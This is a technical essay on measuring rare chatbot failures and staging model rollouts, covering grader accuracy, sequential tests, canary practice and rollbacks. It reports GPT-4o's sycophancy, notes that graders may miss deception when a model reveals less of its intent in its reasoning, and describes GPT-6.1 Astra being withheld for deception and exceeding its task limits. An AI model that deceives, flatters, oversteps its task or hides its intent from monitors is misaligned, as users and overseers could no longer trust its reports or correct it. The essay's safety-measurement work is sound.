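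Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. One fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic reversed the three changes after 34, 15 and 4 days, and credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples. Although these were faults of quality, complaints about misbehavior could be scattered in the same way. A company can make patterns easier to see by automatically recording the model version, country and language with each complaint. If it also runs a canary in each country, it can compare complaint rates between the old and new models. Both methods require complaints to reach the team, which did not happen in India.

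Only a random sample gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, because every reviewable conversation has the same chance of selection. Targeted searches cover far more conversations, looking for particular words or situations, so they can find severe cases that a sample would miss. But somebody has to think of the danger first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when people emailed Altman and other executives to say they had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had.

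Outside reports can arrive quickly when a fault is easy to see and amusing to share. Within days of the April launch, one user showed that ChatGPT had said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Reports of private harm take longer. Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. By November the *Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases were strong evidence of a problem, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many others the reporters had missed.

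### Conversations the company cannot read

Random samples and targeted searches work only on conversations the company is allowed to analyze. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats and everything that reached OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. A preview may therefore reveal nothing about a service that a local business has built on the model, even if many people in the country use it.

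The share of conversations excluded from review may differ between countries, so countries with equal measured failure rates can have different true rates. Suppose the model fails three times as often in excluded conversations as in the rest, perhaps because people choose private settings for sensitive subjects. If graders find 1 failure per 100,000 reviewable conversations in each of two countries, and the excluded share is 10% in the first and 40% in the second, the true rates are 1.2 and 1.8 per 100,000. The second country's true rate is 50% higher.

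Privacy rules also limit how closely a company can examine conversations. Sharma and colleagues did not read conversations without users' permission, so they had models classify 1.5 million of them and summarize the patterns. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user later acted on Claude's advice or kept coming back. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to study changes over a year they had to use rated conversations, which are kept longer but may over-represent problems.

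Other signals depend less on access to the text of conversations. A company can count ratings and abandoned conversations without reading what anyone wrote. People who complain can attach the conversation, and people who post screenshots have chosen to make it public. But someone who has told a chatbot about an abusive partner is unlikely to share the conversation in either way.

A company could require everyone who joins the preview to let graders review their conversations. This would give it access to more conversations, but some people would decline to join, and others would avoid sensitive subjects. The preview might then contain fewer of the conversations in which the worst failures occur.

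### Why most flags can be false

Even a company that is allowed to read every conversation can't review a million of them by hand, so most graders are models. Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose the failure rate is 1 per 100,000, so the preview's million conversations contain 10 real failures. The grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

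| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| **Total** | **1,009** | **998,991** | **1,000,000** |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are real, so a company that reported the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would overstate it a hundredfold. The number of flags is also nearly useless for detecting a change in the failure rate. If the failure rate doubled, flags would rise from about 1,009 to 1,018, which is well within the chance variation of about 32. If the grader's specificity fell to 99.8%, flags would almost double without any change in the chatbot.

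OpenAI similarly warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the numbers it reports. In 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would produce a higher figure even if nobody had those signs. OpenAI's estimate may well be accurate, but only if it wrongly flagged far fewer people than that.

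A grader's accuracy can also change when the model changes. OpenAI's graders often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers to detect deception. Williams and colleagues warn that graders may no longer detect deception if a future model reveals less of its intent in that reasoning. The measured failure rate could then fall while the real one rises.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

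Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The usual correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. Let θ be the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The share of conversations that the grader flags is then

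p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.001009, so θ is (0.001009 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or 1 per 100,000. The formula recovers the true rate exactly here because the example uses the expected number of flags. In a real preview, the number of flags would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. Dividing by 0.899 gives a standard error of 35 failures for an estimate of 10, so the company would have to report a rate of 1 per 100,000 with a standard error of 3.5 per 100,000.

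That assumes the company knows the grader's specificity exactly. In practice, it has to estimate specificity by having people label a sample of conversations. If they label 10,000 harmless ones, the grader will have wrongly flagged about 10 of them, give or take 3. This uncertainty alone adds a standard error of about 35 per 100,000, or 35 times the rate the company is trying to measure. Reducing it to 1 per 100,000 would take about 12 million labels.

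A small error in the specificity estimate can produce an impossible result. If the true specificity is 99.91% and the company uses 99.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of −10 per 100,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labeling between failures and harmless conversations that makes the interval as short as possible. When failures are very rare, almost all the labels should go to harmless conversations, because uncertainty about specificity dominates, and even the best division requires millions of labels.

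The correction is also less reliable when the grader is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As J falls, the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², and the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. Checking J is necessary but not sufficient. The grader in the example has a J of 0.899, but the correction is still useless because false flags outnumber real ones by more than 100 to 1.

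The correction works much better for common failures. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, the same grader would raise about 2,900 correct flags and 1,000 false ones in a million turns. With 10,000 labels to estimate specificity, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 36 per 100,000, or 11% of the rate.

### Checking the flags by hand

Having people read the flagged conversations is more effective for rare failures. Reading 1,009 conversations at two minutes each takes about 34 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm nine failures and remove all the false flags. Dividing nine by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 10 failures. The standard error is about 3.3 instead of 35, because the false flags no longer contribute to it.

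Human reviewers make mistakes, however. If they wrongly confirm as failures 1% of the harmless conversations they read, they add 10 false failures to the 9 real ones. A second reviewer who checks everything the first one confirms would remove most of these errors, unless both make the same ones. This takes little work, because only about 20 conversations need a second check.

Finding what the grader missed is harder. In the example, one real failure lies among nearly a million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of them would almost certainly not include it. The company can instead test the grader on known failures from complaints, earlier models or deliberate attempts to provoke the chatbot. But people noticed those failures, so they may be easier to recognize than the ones the grader misses. The 90% figure could then be too high, and the estimated failure rate too low.

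Using two models in sequence saves money but misses some failures at each step. Sharma and colleagues first used a small, cheap model to discard irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model then classified what remained. If the larger model also recognized 90% of the relevant conversations it received, the two together would find about 81% of all relevant conversations.

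### Reading more of the risky conversations

A company can also find more failures with the same amount of grading by reading a larger share of the conversations that look risky. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, does this to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An existing safety model gives every item a risk score, s. Pinterest also takes into account how many times users saw each item. Without that part, which a chatbot doesn't need, the probability of drawing item i is

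pᵢ = (sᵢ^γ + ε) / Σ(sⱼ^γ + ε)

A larger γ concentrates the sample more heavily on high scores, and the small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score of zero has some chance of selection. The failure rate is then

Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

where the sums run over the sampled items and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Dividing by pᵢ undoes the favoritism, because an item with a hundredth of the chance of selection counts a hundred times as much. A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

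The same idea works with groups. Suppose a risk score divides the preview's million conversations as follows.

| Risk score | Conversations | Real failures | Conversations read | Weight of each failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 95,000 | 3 | 9,500 | 10 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 100 |

On average, readers find 6 failures in the high group, 0.3 in the medium group and 0.01 in the low group. Weighting these counts gives 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, the correct total. A plain random sample of the same size, 23,500 conversations, would have a 79% chance of containing no failures.

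Any single estimate is still rough. About 72% of the time, readers find only the six high-risk failures, and the estimate is 6. Occasionally they also find the low-risk one, and the estimate rises above 100. The standard error is about 11 failures, compared with 20 for the plain sample. The main benefit is that engineers get at least six real cases to study.

If a model reads the sample, people still have to check the conversations it flags. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about nine low-risk conversations, and each of those, if left unchecked, would add 100 failures to the estimate. But people would have only about 30 flags to check, instead of 1,009. The number may be somewhat higher in practice, because a grader is most likely to wrongly flag harmless conversations that have high risk scores.

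In a year of daily use at Pinterest, this kind of sampling increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the type of content. Dobi and colleagues can break down one sample by the viewer's country without collecting a new one. They found that the prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests a company can't substitute one for the other.

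Pinterest's system can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. A chatbot developer should not expect the same sensitivity for rare misbehavior. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contained a failure and the sampling raised that share tenfold, a developer labeling 10,000 conversations a day would find about one failure a day. The violations Pinterest measures must be far more common. For many of them, the grader's interpretation of the rules and changes in what people post cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, so extra labels alone would not help. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to check whether the grader is drifting. It tracks the grader's error rates over time and prefers not to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its main figures.

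### When the grader is weaker in one language

Graders often perform worse in some languages than in others, and human review of the flagged conversations doesn't solve this, because reviewers never see the failures the grader missed. Suppose a preview collects a million conversations each in English and Indonesian, and the model fails twice as often in Indonesian. If the grader is half as sensitive in Indonesian, it will catch about the same number of failures in each language.

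| | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 20 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 45% |
| Failures confirmed by reviewers | 9 | 9 |
| Estimate using the average sensitivity, 60% | 15 | 15 |
| Estimate using each language's own sensitivity | 10 | 20 |

The company confirms nine failures in each language and may wrongly conclude that the model is equally safe in both. Correcting both counts with the grader's average sensitivity makes them look more rigorous but does not remove the error.

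Fiedler found that applying the same correction to two models can reverse the comparison between them. The study used other models to grade the two models' answers to biology questions. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The shared correction produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a grader's accuracy differs between two groups.

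The company can measure the difference by giving the grader 50 known failures in each language, preferably written by native speakers rather than translated. If the grader flags 45 of the English failures and 22 or 23 of the Indonesian ones, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Its sensitivity in Indonesian would still be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 59%. Nine confirmed Indonesian failures could then mean 15 to 29 real ones, and chance variation in the count of nine would widen that range.

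The corrected figures of 10 and 20 are therefore not enough to prove that the model is worse in Indonesian, but they do show that the equal counts are not evidence of equal safety. The company needs a better Indonesian grader, or more people who read Indonesian, before it relies on the counts.

### What to report for each country and language

| Metric | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| Confirmed failures per 100,000 conversations, with a 95% interval | A high failure rate that the worldwide average hides |
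| Grader's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of test cases | A low failure rate that comes from a weak grader |
| Conversations graded, and the number of users they came from | A clean result based on too little evidence |
| Share of traffic that graders may not read | Failures hidden by privacy settings or business use |
| Complaints per 100,000 conversations, and the share that reached the team | Users who can't report a fault, or whose reports get lost |
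| Share of conversations rated, and share of ratings that are thumbs-up | Changes in approval, kept apart from the failure rate |

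## When to pause, roll back or expand

Once a company has failure rates for each country, it has to decide whether to expand, wait, or return users to the old model. Engineers who run large web services have automated much of this decision. Their rules are a good starting point for a chatbot, although they are mostly designed for faults that appear within hours and leave a machine-readable signal.

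### What software engineers do

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A rollout tool installs the new version on a small part of a service. A second program compares that part with a control group on measures such as crashes and failed requests, and returns either pass or fail. If any check fails, the change fails. The program gives no confidence score, because each team would then have to decide for itself what a borderline score meant.

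Kayenta, a public tool from Google and Netflix, leaves more room for judgment. Kaul and Phillips write in *Introducing Kayenta* that it compares the new version with a freshly started copy of the old one, because long-running servers can behave differently from new ones. It then gives the new version a score from 0 to 100. A high score continues the rollout, a low one triggers a rollback, and a score in between can go to a person for approval. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, a passing score of 95, and immediate failure below 75.

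Microsoft releases updates to successive "rings" of users. Its *safe deployment practices* gives an example in which ring 0 contains only Microsoft staff. Ring 1 adds customers who use many parts of the product, ring 2 adds public accounts, ring 3 adds large internal accounts and European customers, and ring 4 adds everyone else. Each ring has a "bake time", a minimum period of use before the release moves to the next ring. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough to reveal most faults, as long as they include a period of peak use. A fix for the most severe kind of fault can skip the rings.

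Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also stages changes by region, starting with two canary regions that serve internal teams and some invited customers, according to Microsoft's *advancing safe deployment practices*. Central policies set the waiting times, and developers can't shorten them just because they feel sure a change is harmless. Amazon requires a minimum amount of use as well as a minimum time. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's example of at least 100 requests of a given type, and its typical wait of 12 hours after the first group of regions. A whole Amazon release can take four or five business days.

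In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty data file without stages to Windows computers running its security program, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but data files of this kind went to everyone at once. An automated check should have rejected the file, but the check was also faulty.

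CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the fault would have been obvious within minutes.

That fault was easy for a canary to catch because it was immediate, common and obvious. Many faults are harder to find, even in ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation service Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

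### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot developer can adopt several of these practices with little change. It can start small, keep a control group on the old model, write its rules in advance, and require a minimum time and a minimum number of conversations. The automatic comparison is harder to adopt because misbehavior is rare.

Suppose the company in the hypothetical preview ran Kayenta for three hours, with half the traffic on each model. Each model would handle about 4,500 conversations. If the old model fails in 5 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 10, there is a 51% chance that neither fails during the test. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* includes an example in which neither version has errors and the new version passes.

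The scoring can also hide a fault that the test detects. In Kayenta, a group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass. If a developer puts 20 kinds of misbehavior in one group and one becomes significantly more common, the score is 95, which is exactly the suggested passing score. Spinnaker lets developers mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it sets the whole score to 0. A developer should do this for every misbehavior it considers serious.

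If no grader has read the conversations, the company has no failure counts to compare. By default, Kayenta leaves metrics without data out of the score, and gives a group of metrics a score of 100 if none of them have data. It automatically fails the canary only if at least half of all metrics have no data, so engineers have to specify which metrics must never be missing.

A day is also too short a wait to catch many chatbot failures. Graders may need a week to label a sample, and a user may take a month to become dependent on the model. Employees, like beta volunteers, may seldom use a test version when they are in distress. Microsoft's example leaves "international related issues" until ring 3, the fourth of five. But a new language is one of the most likely sources of new chatbot failures, so it belongs in an early stage.

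Google's canary service checks only whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, so an abusive chatbot would pass if its predecessor was equally abusive. In its chapter on canaries, Google recommends also checking absolute measures, because a bad canary can harm the control group and make both get worse together. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the new version and the second goes to the old one, but the first answer may change what the user asks next. In a chat, the first answer usually becomes part of the next request, so the company should assign each user to one model and keep them there.

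### Why repeated checks mislead

Kayenta's statistical test gives its stated false-alarm rate only if engineers run it once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* reports that developers at Netflix ran it several times during a canary, hoping to catch faults early.

A company that checks a two-week preview every weekday, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over the ten checks. The chance would be 40% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each includes all the earlier data. With overlapping checks, the chance is about 8% for two checks and 25% for twenty, and it continues to rise as long as the company keeps checking.

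Impatience can also cause the opposite error of approving a bad model. A manager who expands on the first day the results look good is more likely to make this error than one who waits for a date fixed in advance, because even a bad model's results will look good on some days.

A sequential test lets the company check for a rise in failures as often as it likes while keeping the total false-alarm rate at its stated level. It requires stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. If the company instead ran one test at the end, it would have to ignore a clear rise in failures on the third day or act on it without a valid test.

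### A sequential test for a doubled failure rate

The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how well two failure rates explain the data so far. Suppose the old model is known to fail in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company wants to know whether the new one fails in 10. After n graded conversations with x failures, the data are

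2ˣ × e^(−n/20,000)

times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Each failure doubles this ratio, and each additional conversation lowers it slightly.

The company accepts a 5% chance of stopping a model that is as good as the old one, and a 5% chance of expanding one that fails twice as often. The limits for the likelihood ratio are then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and its inverse, 1/19. The company stops the rollout if the ratio reaches 19 and expands it if the ratio falls to 1/19. While the ratio is between these limits, graders keep reading conversations.

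After 100,000 conversations, 12 failures give a ratio of about 28, which is enough to stop, and 2 failures give 1/37, which is enough to expand. The test continues with 3 to 11 failures, since 3 give just over 1/19 and 11 give only 14.

| Graded conversations | Failures expected at the old rate | Failures expected at double the rate | Expand at | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 5 | Not yet possible | 8 or more |
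| 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
| 200,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more |
| 300,000 | 15 | 30 | 17 or fewer | 26 or more |

On average, the test ends after about 175,000 conversations if the new model fails as often as the old one, and after 150,000 if it fails twice as often. A single test with the same error rates would take a little over 300,000. The difference is smaller when the true failure rate lies between those two. At 7 failures per 100,000 conversations, the test takes about 270,000 conversations on average and could reach either conclusion.

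Netflix and Uber use tests that don't require choosing one specific alternative, such as a doubled rate. Without a second limit, such a test ends only when it detects a difference, so it will most likely run forever if there is none. Netflix therefore added a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

The example treats the old rate as known and constant, but failure rates vary from week to week even under one model. A company can avoid relying on the old rate by running both models at once, with equal numbers of users. The new model should then account for half of all failures if the models are equally good, and two thirds if it fails twice as often. Each failure of the new model multiplies the ratio by 4/3, and each failure of the old model multiplies it by 2/3. The limits are still 19 and 1/19. This test needs just under 50 failures on average, which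 means grading about 475,000 conversations per model if the models are equally good and 325,000 if the new one fails twice as often.

Both tests assume that failures are independent. If one user has six abusive conversations, the first test multiplies the ratio by 64, although the company has learned about only one person. Zhao and colleagues handled repeated use at Uber by dividing users into ten groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. That works for common events, but with only a few failures, it is simpler to grade one conversation per user. The preview's 50,000 users would then provide 50,000 conversations, which could be enough to stop the rollout but not to expand it. Expansion takes at least 59,000 conversations, even if none contains a failure.

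Delays in grading can also bias the test. Suppose the company counts a conversation as harmless as soon as an automated grader clears it, but counts a failure only after a person confirms it, which takes three days. Failures from the last three days will be missing from the count, so the model will look safer than it is. The company should count a day's conversations only after reviewers have checked all the ones the grader flagged.

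### Three kinds of trigger

A sequential test can detect a rise in a failure that is common enough to count. A company also needs a rule for events so severe that it should act on the first case, and another for problems nobody has measured yet.

**One confirmed severe event** should be enough to stop a rollout. If a chatbot urges a user to kill himself, the company should not wait for 11 more cases. But it has to define "severe" narrowly. At GPT-5.4's rate, unsafe help with self-harm would occur about 26 times a day in the preview, so a trigger that covered all of it would stop every rollout on the first day, even if the new model were safer than its predecessor. If the old model produced severe events only once in 10 million conversations, an equally safe new model would have about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger during the preview.

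When a new model gives a dangerous reply, the team should first pause the expansion while a second person checks the conversation. Engineers can then send the same message 100 times to both the new model and the old one. If the new model gives the dangerous reply 30 times and the old one never does, returning users to the old model will help. If both give it 30 times, a rollback won't help, and both models need to be repaired.

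To detect a statistical rise in a common failure, the company needs a separate test for each behavior, with stricter limits because there are many tests. With 20 behaviors and a 0.25% false-alarm rate for each, the upper limit rises from 19 to 380, and after 100,000 conversations the rollout stops at 16 failures instead of 12. Zhao and colleagues also suggest adjusting the significance level when a rollout monitors many metrics.

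OpenAI's expert testers were concerned about the GPT-4o update but had no number to support their concern. No statistical rule could have flagged the problem, because none of the metrics measured sycophancy.

When someone raises a vague concern about a new model, the company can hold the next expansion until the concern gets a written answer. Either someone builds a test for the problem, or a named executive explains why the rollout should continue without one. For a complaint that the model flatters people, engineers could write 200 suitable prompts in a day or two and compare the old and new models' answers. A deadline of perhaps a week would keep a vague objection from blocking a release forever. The executive may still make the wrong decision, but will have seen the concern first.

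### False alarms and the power to stop

A pause is much less disruptive than a rollback, so it can rest on weaker evidence. Davidovič and Beyer make a similar point about Google's service. An ordinary monitoring alarm may wake an engineer at four in the morning, whereas a false alarm about a canary usually just delays a release. Delaying a chatbot release has drawbacks too, particularly if the new model is safer than the old one, but the old model keeps running in the meantime.

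Frequent false alarms are still dangerous because people learn to ignore them. Google warns that operators may disable or disregard a canary with noisy metrics, and recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics. Google's canary service also eventually stops flagging a dangerous fault if a developer keeps retrying the release, because the service learns what is normal for each system. A company should therefore record every alarm it overrides and never use overridden alarms to update what counts as normal.

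An alarm can also come too late. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested alarms that monitor live conversations. It measured the share of safe conversations that set off the alarm, and how much of an unsafe conversation had passed, on average, when the alarm correctly went off. A company could score its rollout triggers the same way by applying them to records of earlier launches. Spinnaker lets engineers do this for ordinary software by running a canary analysis on past data.

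Companies differ on who should control a release. In its guide to safe deployment, Microsoft argues that developers should be able to start and control deployments without waiting for operations staff. For Azure, however, central policy sets how fast deployments may proceed. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a dedicated team of engineers who advise on launches, because people who know their product well may never have launched anything to millions of users.

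It makes sense to let many people pause a chatbot's rollout but only a few expand it, because an unnecessary pause delays the release by a few days, while an unjustified expansion can expose millions of people to misbehavior. The engineer on duty at night should be able to pause the rollout without an executive's approval, and so should the person who reads complaints in Indonesian. Restarting should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. The triggers for a pause offer little protection if the team that built the model can both define and waive them.

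A staged rollout also needs rules for when to skip the stages. Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at once to close an extremely critical security hole, and says this is very rare. A chatbot developer needs the same option for safety fixes, but should use it only when users are in danger, not to respond to a competitor's release.

### How long each stage should last

A stage has to continue at least until graders have labeled enough conversations, slow harms have had time to appear, and complaints have had time to arrive.

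The preview produces about 71,000 conversations a day, enough for 175,000 in two and a half days. Reading that many by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 5,800 hours. Even if a model screens the conversations and people check only those it flags, the stage should include at least one full week, since people use chatbots differently on weekends. A language with 5% of the traffic takes four weeks to produce 100,000 conversations, so the stage has to last that long if its users are to have their own sequential test.

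Developers also have to limit what else they change during a rollout. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping ones can distort each other's results. If a developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions on day nine, the test should start again, because the earlier results came from a different version of the product.

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to expand and by how much:

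- A time-based schedule fixes the stages in advance and expands unless an alarm goes off.
- A power-based schedule chooses the next stage's size so that the test can detect a fault of a given size.
- A risk-based schedule expands as fast as possible while keeping the chance of a large loss below a limit.

The risk-based rule is Pr(N × d > C | data) ≤ R, where N is the number of users exposed, d is the estimated harm per user, C is the largest acceptable loss, and R is the accepted chance of exceeding it. In trials with Uber's data and an artificial 5% fault, this rule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, versus 58 for a slow time-based schedule. Both exceeded the acceptable loss in 12% of trials, slightly more than the 10% intended for the risk-based rule. A faster time-based schedule exceeded it in 22%.

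Those trials used a metric that was positive about 70% of the time, and roughly 10,000 observations were enough to find the fault. A chatbot developer can apply the same idea to rare failures with the rule of three. After n clean conversations, a next stage with N conversations could produce as many as 3N/n severe failures. Keeping that below C means

N ≤ C × n / 3

With a limit of 30 severe failures, each clean stage can be followed by one up to ten times its size, so the stage after a million clean conversations can contain ten million. A company that finds 30 severe failures unacceptable can set the limit, C, at 6, but each stage can then be at most twice the size of the one before.

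Going directly from the hypothetical preview to the full launch would mean setting C at 3,000. But the company can't demand certainty by setting C at zero either, because then the rollout would never expand.

### What a rollback can undo

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, returning users to the old model can take from minutes to a day. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. The old model has to be ready to run, with enough servers for everyone, and it has to be better than the new one. The version OpenAI returned to was also too sycophantic.

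Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, is faster than rolling back the model. It can reduce a fault for everyone within minutes, and OpenAI used it against GPT-4o's flattery before the full rollback. But the model itself stays the same. Instructions not to insult users may work for five turns and fail after fifty, and they may work in English but not in Khmer. A new prompt can also cause new faults, so engineers should quickly test even an emergency change and monitor it afterward. A prompt change is best used to limit harm while they prepare a rollback.

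Some of the new model's effects remain after a rollback. Many chatbots save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. If a flattering model has recorded that a user is a misunderstood genius, the old model will receive that note and may treat it as fact. Conversations that users resume also contain the withdrawn model's replies. If the developer trains future models on conversations and ratings from the preview, the fault could return in a later version.

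A company can prepare for a rollback by labeling every saved note, conversation and rating with the version of the model that produced it. After the rollback, it can delete or review the affected notes and keep the conversations out of training. Deleting all the affected notes would be simpler, but users would lose some they rely on, such as a record of an allergy or the progress of a long project. Asking users to review their notes would be fairer, but people who believe a flattering note are unlikely to remove it.

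A rollback can't undo harm that has already happened. A user may have stopped taking a medicine or left a partner on the model's advice. If the chatbot can use tools, it may have sent emails or deleted files. The company can find the affected conversations and contact those users, but it needs staff who speak their languages and a plan made before the preview begins. Telling users what went wrong will help them more than a general notice that the model has changed.

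People also become attached to particular models, which makes both expansion and withdrawal harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users who like the old model may resist a safer one, and preview users who have become attached to a flattering model may feel its removal as a loss. Those who depend on it most could suffer most. These attachments become more common the longer a stage lasts, which is a reason not to extend one without a clear purpose. Telling preview users at the start that the model may be withdrawn would at least prevent surprise.

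### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

When so much cannot be undone, the best time to stop is before anyone has used the model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

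Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra 6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task, which Jackson calls a potentially dangerous combination. A model that oversteps its limits and then misreports what it did is a poor candidate for a preview, because users would be slow to notice the fault and some of its actions could not be reversed.

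OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-4o in 2025. This time its tests measured the relevant behavior, and it acted on the results. It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so holding back one more probably hurt it less than withdrawing its only new model would have.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from researchers, who welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on the company's word alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson credited OpenAI for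 the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it.

Without the test scores and the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a trigger it had set in advance or made a judgment after seeing the results. Either approach can lead to the right decision in one case, but a fixed trigger is more reliable in later ones, when the model may be more valuable and the result closer to the threshold.

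Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. If OpenAI repairs the model, it will need new tests that it did not use in the repair. Similarly, if a company finds a fault in a preview, the repaired model should have to pass tests on conversations the engineers have not seen, and then repeat the stage it failed.

### A plan for the hypothetical preview

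The plan below combines these rules for the company that wants to reach 50 million users. It allows up to 30 severe failures in a stage as the worst case consistent with the previous stage's clean result. The first confirmed severe failure at any stage pauses the rollout. If a sequential test is still undecided at a stage's planned end, the stage continues.

The first stage with real users mainly tests whether complaints reach the team. It produces only about 4,300 conversations, too few to catch rare failures. But at GPT-5.4's rate, they would contain about 90 lies about tools, enough to check that graders recognize them. The third stage lasts four weeks so that slow harms can appear.

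The rollout takes about eight and a half weeks before full launch. That is longer than the gap between some of OpenAI's releases in 2026, so a company would probably reserve it for major new models. The later stages also require a very accurate grader. In a screen of 100 million conversations, a grader with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 100,000, which would take people more than 3,000 hours to read.

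| Stage | People on the new model | Minimum length | Expand if | Pause or roll back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | None | Until tests and replays are finished | The model meets limits set in advance, and every expert concern has a written answer | The model misses a limit, as GPT-6.1 Astra did |
| Check of the channels | 1,000 in three countries | 3 days | Test complaints in every language reach the team, and graders recognize known failures | Complaints get lost, or a common failure clearly rises |
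| Preview | 50,000, with 50,000 others on the old model | 2 weeks | The sequential tests favor expansion, and a million screened conversations contain no severe failure | A sequential test reaches its upper limit |
| Wider preview | 250,000, including new languages | 4 weeks | Ten million screened conversations contain no severe failure, and long-term users show no new harms | One language does much worse than the rest, or dependence on the model rises |
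| Large stage | 5 million | 2 weeks | 100 million screened conversations contain no severe failure | A failure too rare for earlier stages appears |
| Full launch | 50 million, except 1% who keep the old model for a month | Monitoring continues | No further expansion | Any of the earlier triggers occurs |
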